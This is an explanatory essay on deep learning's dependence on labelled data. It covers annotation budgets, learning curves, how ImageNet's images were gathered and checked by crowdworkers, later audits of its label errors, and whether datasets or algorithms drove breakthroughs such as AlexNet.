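# Deep learning's dependence on labelled data and the cost of annotation

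## What labelled data is and what it costs to make

Deep learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program called a neural network learns a task from examples, whereas older programs followed rules that people wrote. For much of the field's recent history, those examples came with answers, such as the name of the object in a photograph, the transcript of a recording or the diagnosis for an X-ray. Each answer is called a label, or annotation, and the person who produces it is an annotator, who may be a stranger paid online, a student or a radiologist. Training a network to reproduce the labels is called supervised learning. In 2012 a neural network trained this way won a competition on ImageNet, a collection of millions of photographs that people had sorted by content. Researchers still disagree about how much of that success was due to the network and how much to the sorting.

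### Learning from labelled examples

LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) explain the procedure with a classifier that sorts pictures into houses, cars, people and pets. The input is a picture represented as numbers, one or more for each pixel. The network multiplies and adds those numbers through many layers, using many adjustable numbers called weights, and outputs four scores, one for each category.

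Suppose the picture shows a cat and is labelled "pet", and the untrained network's scores, converted to probabilities, are 40% car, 30% house, 20% pet and 10% person. A formula then measures the error, which is how far this output is from the label. A common formula takes the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, here −ln 0.20, or about 1.61. If the network had put 100% on "pet", the error would be zero. The training program uses calculus to find which way to change each weight to lower the error, then moves every weight slightly in that direction. The network might then put 25% on "pet" for the same picture, for an error of 1.39. The program repeats this over the whole collection, usually many times. LeCun and colleagues compare the weights to knobs, and a typical system in 2015 had hundreds of millions of them.

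This procedure uses the label only to measure the error, but every adjustment depends on that measurement. If an annotator has marked the cat as a car, the program turns the knobs towards "car" just as it would if the label were correct.

A network with that many weights can memorise its examples, so a good score on them proves little. The remedy is to split the data in two, which Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends. The program adjusts the weights using only the training data, and researchers report the error on the test data. Test data need labels too, and some of those are wrong. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* estimates that an average of at least 3.3% of test labels are wrong across ten datasets, and 6% are wrong in the ImageNet images that researchers commonly use for testing. Correcting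 the mistakes in ImageNet and in a smaller dataset, CIFAR-10, did not change the ranking of models. Errors on this scale seem to distort the reported error rate more than they distort comparisons between models.

Labels also differ in where they come from. *How small is big enough?* (Souza, Geuna and Rodríguez, 2025) reconstructs the history of CIFAR-10, partly from interviews, and that history includes weak labels, labels made by hand and training without labels. In 2006 three researchers released some 80 million tiny images that they had collected automatically from search engines, each loosely tagged with one of 53,464 English nouns. Such tags are called weak labels. They are cheap because they come from an existing source, but partly wrong because a search for a noun also returns pictures of other things. Alex Krizhevsky, then a student in Toronto, complained that the collection had no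 reliable labels, so in August 2008 the students at a summer school spent part of their time labelling a portion of it by hand. The result included CIFAR-10, with 60,000 images in ten categories. Krizhevsky also found that first training one layer of a network on unlabelled images made the network markedly better at recognising objects. The modern relative of that step is self-supervised learning, which takes its training task from the data itself, such as predicting a hidden part of a picture.

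### The learning curve

How many labels are enough? The usual answer takes the form of a learning curve, which relates a model's error on test data to the number of training examples:

error = a × m^b

Here m is the number of examples, a sets the height of the curve, and b, a negative number, sets how steeply it falls. Under this power law, each tenfold increase in data cuts the error by the same percentage. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) reports such curves for images, speech, translation and language modelling, with b usually between −0.07 and −0.35.

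The formula holds only for the middle of the curve. With too little data, the model does no better than guessing; on ImageNet, which has a thousand categories, this lasted until there were roughly 25 images per category. At the other end of the curve, the error reaches a floor, called irreducible error, that more examples can't lower. Part of this floor comes from ambiguous data, such as a blurred photograph that could fit two categories equally well, and wrong labels raise it further. Hestness and colleagues reached the floor only on toy problems, so they could only infer where it lies in real applications.

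Halving the error in the middle region requires k times as much data, where k^b = ½, so k = 2^(1/|b|). Small differences in b therefore make very large differences in the cost of labelling.

| Exponent b | Error left after ten times the data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 32% | 4 times as much |
| −0.3 | 50% | about 10 times as much |
| −0.1 | 79% | about 1,000 times as much |

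In *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*, Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos (2019) projected that improving on the best models of the day by 1.4 to 3.9 times would require datasets 33 times as large for speech recognition and 971 times as large for models that predict text letter by letter.

Near the floor, cutting the error by a given proportion takes much more data. *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data* (2026) adds the floor as a constant, c, in the equation error = a × m^b + c. If a model has an error of 10%, of which 4 points are floor, halving the error to 5% means reducing the other 6 points to 1. At b = −0.3, that takes nearly 400 times the data, compared with ten times if there were no floor. No amount of data would bring the error to 3%, because that is below the floor.

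Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, uses a simple model to derive a power law for how error falls as examples are added. The model assumes that a learner masters each situation on first meeting it, so its error is the chance that the next situation is new. If all situations are equally common, error falls quickly, at an exponential rate. If a few are common and a long tail of others is rare, most new examples repeat what the learner already knows, and error follows a power law. This is an appealing explanation for why a learner gains less from the millionth photograph than from the thousandth, but the model leaves out generalisation from one situation to another, as Novikov acknowledges, and other mechanisms produce curves of the same shape.

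The curve is predictable, which helps anyone budgeting for labels. *How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?* (2025) fitted a similar curve to the performance of chest X-ray classifiers trained on small numbers of labelled cases, in one setting no more than 20 positive examples, and used it to estimate how many labelled cases they would need to reach a clinically relevant score. A hospital could in principle do the same before hiring annotators.

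### The price of a label

The core of an annotation budget is a multiplication:

cost = items × judgements per item × seconds per judgement × hourly wage ÷ 3,600

Annotators make mistakes and disagree, so buyers often pay several people to label the same item. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, assigns three workers to each image by default for classification and five for drawing boxes around objects. Recruiting, checking and software add to the cost.

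Suppose a project has 100,000 images and needs three judgements per image on one yes-or-no question. A crowdworker (someone who does small paid tasks online) might need ten seconds to judge whether a photograph contains a dog, so the work would take 3 million seconds, or 833 hours. *What is your pricing?*, from the crowdwork platform Prolific, lists a minimum of $8 an hour and a recommended rate of $12. At $12, the wages are $10,000. Prolific's fee, a third of wages for universities and about 43% for companies, raises the total to about $13,300 for a university or $14,300 for a company.

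Now suppose the images are chest X-rays and the question is whether they show signs of pneumonia. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026), radiologists earned an average of $183.43 an hour in May 2025. At ten seconds a judgement, the wages come to $153,000. But a careful reading takes longer. At one minute each, the readings would take 5,000 hours, about two and a half years of full-time work for one doctor, and the wages would be roughly $917,000. The higher wage multiplies the cost by 15, and the slower reading multiplies it by another six. Using one reading per image instead of three would cut the bill to $306,000 but leave no second opinion to catch a mistake. The supply of radiologists is also limited, since the United States employed only 26,770 of them.

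Whether that saving is reckless depends on what the labels are for. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports a proof that collecting one noisy label per item is the best policy for ranking models when annotators are unreliable. That result does not apply to a hospital that wants a trustworthy diagnosis for each patient.

In real projects, the number of seconds each label takes is often the least certain part of a cost estimate. *LINEAGE* (2026), a dataset that traces which AI papers build on which, estimated that a person would need 20 to 60 seconds to sort a paper by type. At $10 an hour, sorting all 121,048 papers would cost between $6,700 and $20,200. More complicated labels take far longer and cost more. *PublicWorkforceTaskPrice*, AWS's price menu for Amazon Mechanical Turk, started at 1.2 cents for classifying an image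 and 84 cents for semantic segmentation, which assigns every pixel to a category. Amazon set 30 September 2026 as the closing date for Mechanical Turk, the marketplace where ImageNet's makers had found their annotators, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026).

Checking labels can cost as much as making them. For *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowdworkers decided whether "they" in a sentence meant one person or several, at $40.98 per 100 examples. The researchers discarded the answers of unreliable workers but still had to pay them, which raised the cost of 100 usable examples to $93.33. Local students had a higher initial cost, $68.75, but were cheaper per usable example. *A Law Reasoning Benchmark for LLM with Tree-Organized Structures* (2025) included checking from the start. Its 45 law students earned $7.50 an hour, and each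 annotation took an average of 55 minutes to label and another 20 to verify. The total of $4,247 for 566 hours is low for legal work and reflects student wages more than the value of the labels.

### Two versions of the claim about datasets

If labels cost this much and returns diminish this steeply, a shortage of labelled data could plausibly have held the whole field back. The strong form of this claim, which this history has to test, is that suitable algorithms had already been published and breakthroughs came when somebody built the right dataset. In Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms*, Alexander Wissner-Gross supported this claim by dating six famous advances. On average, the key algorithm was about eighteen years old when the advance came, and the key dataset was less than three. Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI* extends the argument to chatbots and suggests that without AlexNet,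 the network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, some other design might have come along that could make use of the dataset.

The dates are suggestive, but they don't account for computing power. An advance that depended on faster chips would also pair an old algorithm with a recent dataset, because people tend to build large datasets once machines can process them. It is also inconsistent to date an algorithm from its earliest precursor but a dataset from its latest edition.

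The weak form of the claim is that large labelled datasets were necessary, along with computing power and better algorithms. The conference tutorial *Deep Learning* (Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, 2015) listed lots of data, flexible models, computing power and good built-in assumptions as joint ingredients. Souza and colleagues also treat data, computing power and algorithms as necessary, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still names the same three inputs. Few people would dispute this version, but it is much less informative because it doesn't identify which ingredient was scarce at any given moment.

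Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that whether one input can become a bottleneck depends on how complementary the inputs are. If data and algorithms are complements, like flour and yeast, the scarcer one limits output. If one can substitute for the other, a shortage of labels only makes progress more expensive. The learning curve shows how much data a better algorithm can replace. Hestness and colleagues found that better network designs lowered a but did not change b. A design that halves a therefore has the same effect as ten times the data at b = −0.3, and a thousand times the data at b = −0.1, where the curve is flatter.

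Several kinds of evidence could distinguish the two forms. If error on a fixed set of labelled images keeps falling steeply as networks and chips improve, labels were not the only thing missing. Another test is to train an old algorithm on the new data. If the strong form is right, the old algorithm should do nearly as well as a new one. Timing is also evidence, provided that the record includes hardware. Swapping one dataset for another tests a narrower question, whether ImageNet in particular was indispensable for telling good designs from bad. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems reports that well-known vision models rank in exactly the same order on ImageNot, a substitute for ImageNet, as on the original. This is evidence that ImageNet was not indispensable, but it leaves open whether the field needed some large labelled collection.

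The strongest evidence against both forms of the claim would be a model trained without hand labels that matches the best supervised models. That would show that data is necessary but labelling is only one way of using it. Two of the four data sources Freethink lists, web text and automatic checkers such as calculators, involve no annotators.

None of these tests fully isolates the effect of one input, because the inputs interact. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributed 88% of its estimated efficiency gains in language models to two innovations whose benefit grows with computing power. An experiment on a small machine would have undervalued both, and a comparison of old and new algorithms on a small dataset could similarly undervalue the new ones.

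## How the 14 million images of ImageNet were labelled

Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who led the ImageNet project, started from an assumption close to the weak form of the claim about datasets. She thought computers would get much better at recognising objects only if they could learn from a large, varied and accurately labelled collection of pictures. *Searching for Computer Vision North Stars* (Li and Krishna, 2022) adds that the team expected good data to help people design better models, whereas on the strong form of the claim, suitable algorithms already existed.

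### The plan and its critics

When Li arrived at Princeton in January 2007, most researchers worked with collections small enough for a few people to label by hand. Caltech 101, which Li had helped to make, has about 9,000 pictures in 101 categories. PASCAL VOC, a leading benchmark of the time, covered 20 kinds of object. Larger collections had other faults. The ESP game asked two players to type words for the same picture until they matched, which produced labels for millions of images. But only 60,000 of those images were publicly available, and hurried players tended to type "bird" where a dataset might need "sparrow". The 80 million tiny images behind CIFAR-10 were free but full of mistakes. In *ImageNet*, the 2009 paper that introduced Li's dataset, Deng, Dong and colleagues estimated that only 10–25% of the tiny images in each category were clean.

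Li took her categories from WordNet, a database of English words that the Princeton psychologist George Miller had begun in 1985. WordNet groups words with the same meaning and arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so that "husky" sits below "working dog", which sits below "dog". Each meaning of a word has its own entry, so a river bank and a financial bank are listed separately. Li learned about WordNet from Christiane Fellbaum, a linguist who had worked on it for twenty years and had the office next door (Schwarz, *In the hallways of Princeton, a fascination with the human mind*, 2025). WordNet had about 80,000 groups of nouns. Li's team wanted 500 to 1,000 pictures for most of them, or around 50 million in all.

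Few of Fei-Fei Li's colleagues saw the point of building ImageNet. Olga Russakovsky, who later worked on it as a graduate student, told Schwarz that "prestige comes from building models" and that most people wondered why collecting a dataset would be intellectually interesting. Fei-Fei Li won none of the federal grants she applied for. When the team presented ImageNet at a conference in 2009, sceptics asked why anyone would collect images of thousands of kinds of object when computers couldn't yet recognise one kind well. Kai Li, a senior Princeton professor, did back the project, and his student Jia Deng became the lead author of the 2009 paper.

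### From students to crowdworkers

*Where have we been?*, a 2017 talk by Li and Deng, describes three attempts to label the images. The first relied on Princeton undergraduates, whom Li planned to pay $10 an hour, but they were far too slow. The second was to use computer-vision programs to help choose the pictures. The team gave this up because a dataset made by a program can only match the best programs of its day, and ImageNet was supposed to train better ones. The third began in summer 2008, when the team discovered Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

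Li and Krishna date the crowd's work to 2007–2009, and Li and Deng to 2007–2010, but documents from the time show that it started and ended later than either account says. Li's 2010 talk, *crowdsourcing, benchmarking & other cool things*, counted no images in July 2008, 3 million in December 2008 and 11 million in April 2010. Her *ImageNet Spring 2010 Release announcement* (2010) also gives more than 11 million images, in 15,500 categories. Her *ImageNet Spring 2011 Release announcement* (January 2011) gives more than 12 million in 17,500. The final count is 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories, which *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) dates to August 2014.

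Li started ImageNet in 2007, and the crowd workers began in the second half of 2008. About 2 million of the 14 million images were added after January 2011, so Schwarz is wrong that the collection had passed 14 million by 2010.

The version that Deng and colleagues described in 2009 had 3.2 million images in 5,247 categories, from 12 branches of WordNet such as mammals, vehicles and fruit. They hoped to reach 50 million images within two years, but the final dataset has about 14 million.

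Li said in a 2010 talk that the project hired more than 25,000 Mechanical Turk workers in 2008 and 2009. The most commonly cited figure, 49,000 workers from 167 countries, comes from a 2017 talk and covers only the period up to 2010, so more people may have worked on the full collection.

### From search results to labels

The pictures came from Google, Yahoo, Flickr and MSN, according to a 2009 ImageNet project poster. For each category, the team searched for every synonym listed in WordNet. Search engines returned at most about a thousand pictures per query, so the team also added words from the category above, turning "whippet" into "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound". It then repeated the searches in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. After removing duplicates, the team had an average of more than 10,000 candidate pictures per category.

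Most of the candidate images found by search were wrong. Deng and colleagues cite an average accuracy of about 10% for image searches, which would leave roughly 1,000 good pictures per category. In her talk, Li gave a higher average of 26% for mammals, but accuracy varied enormously between categories. About 80% of the candidates for "bottlenose dolphin" were right, but only 4% for "walrus" and 1% for "fanaloka", a small carnivore from Madagascar.

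Next, workers on Mechanical Turk checked the candidate pictures. A worker saw a set of pictures with a definition and a link to Wikipedia, and clicked on the pictures that showed the object. This yes-or-no judgement is much quicker than naming an object. The instructions told workers to accept a picture even if the object was partly hidden or surrounded by clutter, because the team wanted variety. Some workers skipped the definition, so they could mistake the intended meaning of a word like "keyboard", which in WordNet can also mean a set of hooks for hanging keys. The team added a quiz to check that workers had read the definition.

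Deng and colleagues set the number of votes separately for each category. One yes was not enough to accept a picture, and asking the same number of people about every picture would have wasted money on easy categories or let errors through in hard ones. For each category, they asked at least ten people to vote on each picture in a random sample. They used those votes to calculate how likely a picture was to belong in the category after any combination of yes and no votes. For each remaining picture, they collected votes until this probability reached a fixed threshold.

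Their example compares "cat" with "Burmese cat", a breed that many people can't tell from others.

| Votes so far | Probability that "cat" is right | Probability that "Burmese cat" is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 yes | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| 2 yes | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| 3 yes | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 2 yes, 1 no | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| 1 yes, 1 no | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| 1 no | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| 2 no | 0.02 | 0.12 |

If the threshold is 0.95, a picture of a cat passes after two yes votes, which give a probability of 0.97, but a picture of a Burmese cat has reached only 0.90 after three. Each extra yes roughly doubles the odds in favour of "Burmese cat", from about 2 to 1 after one vote to 5 to 1 after two and 9 to 1 after three. At that rate, it takes about five yes votes in a row to reach 0.97. Deng and colleagues also mention five as the number of people a Burmese cat might need. Rejections affect the budget even more, because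 most candidates in most categories were wrong. Two no votes almost rule out a cat but leave a 12% chance of a Burmese cat.

Voting removes random mistakes but not shared ones. If most workers mistake one species of snake for another, more votes only make the wrong answer look more certain. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that one expert label beats the average of ten crowd labels on categories that are hard to tell apart.

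In ImageNet's first paper, Deng and colleagues ran a small test of whether this checking helped a program recognise 16 kinds of animal. The program found the 100 most similar pictures in ImageNet's mammal branch and chose the answer by a vote among their labels. It did better with the checked pictures than with the raw search results. Accuracy then rose substantially when they switched to a better algorithm that also used full-resolution pictures.

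### What the labelling cost

Li's 2010 talk included the calculation that ruled out doing the work with students:

40,000 categories × 10,000 candidates × 3 checks ÷ 2 images a second = 600 million seconds

Labelling 400 million images would require 1.2 billion judgements, which would take one person about 19 years without sleep. That is 167,000 hours of work, or 83 years at 2,000 hours a year. At the $10 an hour that Li had planned to pay undergraduates, the wages would be $1.67 million. Li has also said the student plan would have taken 90 years, based on how fast students could find pictures by hand.

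The speed is the least reliable number in the calculation, because half a second per image leaves time for little more than one glance. At two seconds per image, the wages would be $6.7 million, and at ten seconds, a reasonable time for a person who sees one photograph at a time, they would be $33 million. Mechanical Turk allowed many people to work at once, though it didn't reduce the total amount of work. A thousand people could finish 167,000 hours of work in about a month of eight-hour days.

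Li's team does not seem to have published what it paid. The 2009 paper, the 2010 talk and the release announcements give neither a total nor a price per image, but the hours worked can be roughly estimated. ImageNet ended up with 21,841 categories instead of 40,000. If workers checked 10,000 candidate images per category three times each, at two images a second, they spent about 91,000 hours. That averages less than two hours for each of the 49,000 workers, although some surely did far more than others.

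The hourly wage is just as uncertain. Mechanical Turk paid people "a few cents at a time" (The Next Web, *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI*, 2026), and the buyer set the price of each task. One estimate from 2013 put average earnings at about a dollar an hour. Other estimates were $5 to $9, and in 2019 a typical worker earned around $7 an hour for five to eight hours a week. At wages of $1 to $7 an hour and half a second to two seconds per judgement, ImageNet's labels would have cost between about $90,000 and $2.5 million, plus Amazon's commission. Even the top of that range is modest, at about 18 cents per accepted image.

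Low pay was part of the reason. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Kauffman (2026) describes relying on the site as a full-time job after an illness in 2015. Kauffman writes that a handful of institutions followed fair-pay guidelines, but the work was typically underpaid. Defenders of the site argued that workers had chosen to accept low pay. Kauffman replies, "I had no meaningful choice." Surveys suggest that few workers depended on Mechanical Turk to this extent; in one, about 7% saw it as something like a full-time job.

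Li had anticipated the criticism. One slide in the 2010 talk reads, "So are we exploiting chained prisoners?" The next slides show survey data on Mechanical Turk workers, with a typical Stanford graduate student's income marked for comparison. The income data do not show how much ImageNet paid the workers.

### How many labels are wrong

Deng and colleagues reported that 99.7% of the labels were right, based on an independent group's check of the pictures in 80 randomly chosen categories. Russakovsky and colleagues later checked 1,500 test images from the ImageNet competition, which used 1,000 of the categories, and found five errors, again an accuracy of 99.7%. The 2009 poster gives a more cautious figure for average accuracy, "over 97%".

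Later audits of the competition's validation set of 50,000 images found many more mistakes. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller estimated in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* (2021) that 6% of its labels were wrong. In 2020, Beyer and colleagues had asked people to judge categories that models proposed for each image. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that these raters accepted none of the proposals for 6% of the images. This is a slightly different measure, because raters could accept a proposed category for an image whose original label was wrong.

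The most thorough and most recent audit is *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, published in August 2026. Seven trained annotators relabelled the whole validation set with suggestions from AI models. Volkov and colleagues conclude that about 12% of the original labels are wrong.

| What the annotators found | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One valid category, and the original label is right | 28,685 | 57.4% |
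| Several valid categories, including the original label | 15,279 | 30.6% |
| One valid category, and the original label is wrong | 2,763 | 5.5% |
| Several valid categories, but not the original label | 1,387 | 2.8% |
| No valid ImageNet category | 1,886 | 3.8% |

Chance can't explain the gap between error rates of 0.3% and 12%. The organisers had split the new images randomly between the validation and test sets, so at a rate of 12% Russakovsky and colleagues should have found about 180 errors among their 1,500 images. They found five, so the two teams must have counted different things as errors, or one of them missed many.

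Both probably happened. The original workers saw one name at a time and decided only whether the picture showed that object, so they had little reason to think of a better name. Volkov's annotators first studied related categories together, looked up species online and saw other likely categories beside each picture. Non-experts checking quickly would have accepted the label "Saharan horned viper" on one photograph, but Volkov's annotators traced it to a wildlife biologist in Utah and changed the label to "sidewinder", a nearly identical snake.

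Some categories also contained pictures that did not match their definitions. "Ear, spike, capitulum" is supposed to mean a spike of grain, but most of its pictures show corn on the cob and other forms of maize. The pictures labelled "tiger cat" include striped tabbies, small wild cats and tigers. Whether such labels are errors depends on whether the auditor judges them by the WordNet definition or by what the category's pictures show. Volkov and colleagues preferred to rename a category to fit its pictures, so applying the WordNet definitions more strictly would probably give an error rate above 12%.

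Pictures with several objects are a separate problem. One photograph labelled "computer mouse" also shows a keyboard, a phone, a desk and four other ImageNet categories. The label is correct, but under the usual scoring a model that answers "desk" gets no credit. The estimated share of such pictures is 11.0% in the audit by Northcutt and colleagues, 14.9% in Beyer's and 33.3% in Volkov's. An earlier paper from Volkov's group, *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), found a share of roughly 40% in 625 of the categories.

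Much of this spread reflects how thoroughly the annotators searched each image. Volkov's team first labelled every object it could find, including some only a few dozen pixels across, and later labelled only what a person notices on first viewing. The share of pictures with more than one object is hard to interpret without a rule for which objects count.

Correcting the labels changed most models' scores less than might be expected from a 12% error rate. Models trained on ImageNet's own labels gained at most about 1.2 percentage points, and the best of them gained 0.05. General-purpose models that handle both text and images, such as GPT-5.4, gained five to six points. A plausible explanation is that models trained on the original labels had learned the annotators' habits along with the objects. The new labels also reordered the middle of the ranking, where EfficientNetV2 fell from third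 to fifth of ten models. An earlier partial relabelling by the same group had also changed the ranking, but the corrections by Northcutt and colleagues had not. Volkov and colleagues also gave credit for any valid label, so the wrong labels may not be the only cause of these changes.

Mistakes are more common in some of the test sets built from ImageNet. In 2019 Recht and colleagues made a new test set, ImageNetV2, by closely imitating the original procedure. To estimate its errors, Volkov and colleagues took images on which two AI models agreed. The models' shared answer differed from the corrected label for 4.7% of these images in ImageNet, and from the official label for 11.2% in ImageNetV2. They attribute the difference to wrong labels, which implies at least 436 among ImageNetV2's 10,000 images. But this assumes that ImageNetV2's images are no harder for the models than ImageNet's.

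Wrong labels are more common in test sets made up of images that models get wrong, since a model can fail on an image because it is difficult or because its label is wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* estimates that 36% to 44% of the images in one such set, ImageNet-Hard, are mislabelled.

Some categories were a problem even when workers applied them accurately. In 2020 the project's researchers identified 2,702 categories of people that could cause models to behave badly, and ImageNet has since removed them from the full dataset. The 1,000 competition categories did not change.

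The audits measured error rates on validation images that the organisers collected separately for the competition, not on ImageNet's own 14.2 million images. Volkov and colleagues make no claim about the 1.28 million labelled training images that AlexNet learned from in 2012. Those images differ systematically from the validation images, so the 12% figure may not hold for them.

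## The 2012 ImageNet competition and the claim that datasets set the pace

Few people noticed the full ImageNet dataset when it came out in 2009. In 2010 Li's team picked 1,000 of its categories, with about 1.2 million training photographs, and invited other researchers to compete at recognising them. Li started the contest to draw attention to the dataset, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*.

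Every team received the same labelled training images. The organisers also released test images but withheld their labels, and teams submitted their answers for scoring. A program could name five categories for each image and got credit if one of them matched the label. No category could contain another, so the list of categories never included both "dog" and "husky". PASCAL VOC, a similar contest that had run since 2005, offered only about 20,000 images in 2010.

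The winners of 2010 and 2011 used support vector machines, a well-established method, with hand-designed visual features. The 2010 winner had an error rate of 28.2%, and the 2011 winner was barely better. Li later wrote that it was time to wonder whether she had lost her bet.

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered AlexNet, the first deep neural network in the ImageNet competition. Its error rate was 16.4%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, and the next three teams were within four points of the runner-up. Many accounts give 15.3%, but Russakovsky and colleagues record that this figure came from an entry that also used outside training data, so 16.4% is the fairer comparison.

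All of these teams had the same 1.2 million labels and had made very little progress with them in two years, so the dataset was clearly not sufficient on its own. A supporter of the strong claim can answer that a breakthrough also requires someone to pair the dataset with a suitable old algorithm, and nobody had entered a neural network before 2012. Whether anyone could have entered one much earlier depends on what else AlexNet needed.

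### What AlexNet owed to labels, chips and methods

AlexNet was a convolutional network, a design that LeCun had developed about twenty years earlier to read handwritten digits. Such a network slides the same small filters across the whole picture, so a filter that learned to detect an edge in one corner can detect it anywhere. Understanding AI describes few design differences between AlexNet and LeCun's networks of the 1990s. The big difference was size. A network that LeCun described in 1998 had seven layers and 60,000 weights, while AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million.

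Training so many weights took a lot of computing power. Krizhevsky and Sutskever used two Nvidia graphics cards, which were designed for video games and do many small calculations at once. Training took five to six days. According to Understanding AI, the cards were hundreds of times faster than an ordinary processor. On a processor 200 times slower, the same run would have taken about three years. The cards' memory still limited the network's size.

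AlexNet needed a lot of labelled images. It had about 50 weights for every training image, and its makers found that memorisation was a serious problem even with 1.2 million images. Their main remedy was a new method called dropout, which switches off a random selection of the network's units for each training image so that the network can't rely on any one unit to store an answer. The team also used a simpler type of unit that learned faster. The arrangement of the layers mattered too, as removing any one of the five convolutional layers made the results worse, although each held less than 1% of the weights.

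*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) cites a test by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who rebuilt one of LeCun's networks from 1989 and added modern methods such as dropout. With the same data and computing power, the updated network made fewer than half as many errors. The task was recognising handwritten digits, which is much easier than ImageNet, but the result suggests that the algorithm published in 1989 still had a lot missing.

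Progress after 2012 also came without any change to the training images. The contest drew 24 teams in 2013, more than in its first three years combined, and most of them used convolutional networks. By 2014 the best error rate was 6.7%. The learning curve implies that AlexNet would have needed about 20 times as many labels to match that, assuming an exponent of −0.3.

In another part of the contest, the organisers could compare the effect of new labels with that of new methods. Here a program had to find and draw a box around every object in a picture, and between 2013 and 2014 the labelled training set grew. The score, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 100 and rewards a program for finding objects without raising false alarms. One team, from the University of Amsterdam, tried several combinations:

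| Amsterdam's method | Training data | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 2013 set | 22.6 |
| 2013 | 2014 set | 26.3 |
| 2014 | 2014 set | 32.0 |
| 2014 | 2014 set plus the 1,000-category images | 35.4 |

This team gained 7.1 points from labels and 5.7 from the better method. Russakovsky and colleagues emphasize methods more, because the winning score across all teams rose by 21.3 points, while each addition of data gained any given team only one to four points. Both readings seem fair, because more labels reliably helped the teams that had them, while the largest gains came from moving to a better approach.

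### One set of labels, many projects

ImageNet's influence spread well beyond the contest because researchers could reuse networks trained on it. The early layers of such a network detect edges and textures, which are useful for almost any visual task. To build a program that recognises scenes, for example, a researcher can take a trained AlexNet, replace its last layer with one that has an output for each type of scene, and train it briefly on a much smaller set of labelled scenes. The long initial training is called pretraining, and the short training on the new task is called fine-tuning.

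By 2016 this was the standard approach in computer vision, according to *What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?* (Huh, Agrawal and Efros, 2016). Researchers used it to find objects, recognise actions, estimate body poses and write captions without paying again for the 1.2 million labels.

Huh and colleagues tested how many of those labels the reuse depended on. They trained AlexNet from scratch on reduced versions of ImageNet, then fine-tuned each network on other tasks. The table shows their scores for finding objects in PASCAL VOC images. The last column gives the share of pretraining's benefit that remained, with a network that had no pretraining counted as zero.

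| Pretraining data | Score | Share of the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3 | 0% |
| 1,000 categories, 125 images each | 49.8 | 50% |
| All images, sorted into 127 broad categories | 55.5 | 84% |
| 1,000 categories, 500 images each | 57.0 | 92% |
| Full competition set | 58.3 | 100% |

About a tenth of the images gave half of the benefit, and half of the images gave nearly all of it, so ImageNet's makers could have labelled far fewer for this purpose.

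More surprisingly, a network trained only on broad categories did almost as well on new tasks as one trained on narrower ones. This matters for cost because broad categories can take fewer votes to confirm. Annotators needed about five votes to confirm a Burmese cat and two to confirm a cat. The network could also tell apart many of the narrower categories that its labels had merged. When Huh and colleagues removed every category that overlapped with PASCAL VOC's 20 kinds of object, the score fell by only half a point, so the network was not simply reusing what it knew about those objects.

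However, Huh and colleagues tested only AlexNet, and suggested that larger networks might make better use of the extra images. Accuracy on ImageNet itself also rose steadily as they added data, so a team trying to win the contest had good reason to want all the labelled images.

Reusing ImageNet-trained networks also had limits. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* reports that on two small datasets with closely related categories, starting from a network trained on ImageNet's labels brought little benefit over starting from scratch. Network designs that did better on ImageNet still did better on these datasets, so ImageNet was useful there mainly for choosing a design.

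### Wissner-Gross's six breakthroughs

In his essay for Edge, Wissner-Gross treats ImageNet as one example of a general pattern. He offers the idea as a hypothesis, and it has four steps:

1. Each breakthrough in AI had a key algorithm and a key dataset.
2. The algorithm had been public for many years before the breakthrough, but the dataset for only a few.
3. Whichever ingredient arrived last was probably the one holding the breakthrough back.
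4. Building the right datasets sooner would therefore bring breakthroughs sooner, perhaps ten times as fast as work on algorithms alone.

His evidence is the age of each ingredient at the time of six advances.

| Advance | Algorithm's age | Dataset | Dataset's age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | 10 years | Spoken newspaper articles and other texts | 3 years |
| Deep Blue beats Kasparov at chess, 1997 | 14 | 700,000 grandmaster games | 6 |
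| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | 17 | Text from web and news pages | 0 |
| Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | 20 | 8.6 million documents, many from Wikipedia | 1 |
| GoogLeNet recognises objects, 2014 | 25 | ImageNet competition images | 4 |
| DeepMind's program plays Atari games, 2015 | 23 | A collection of more than 50 games | 2 |
| **Average** | **18.2** | | **2.7** |

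The arithmetic is right. The algorithms' ages add up to 109 years and the datasets' to 16, and in every case the algorithm was at least seven years older. But Wissner-Gross chose the cases from the most publicised advances of the previous thirty years, knowing that each had succeeded. A fair sample would include good datasets that sat unused until something else changed, or that led nowhere, as ImageNet would have seemed to in 2010 and 2011.

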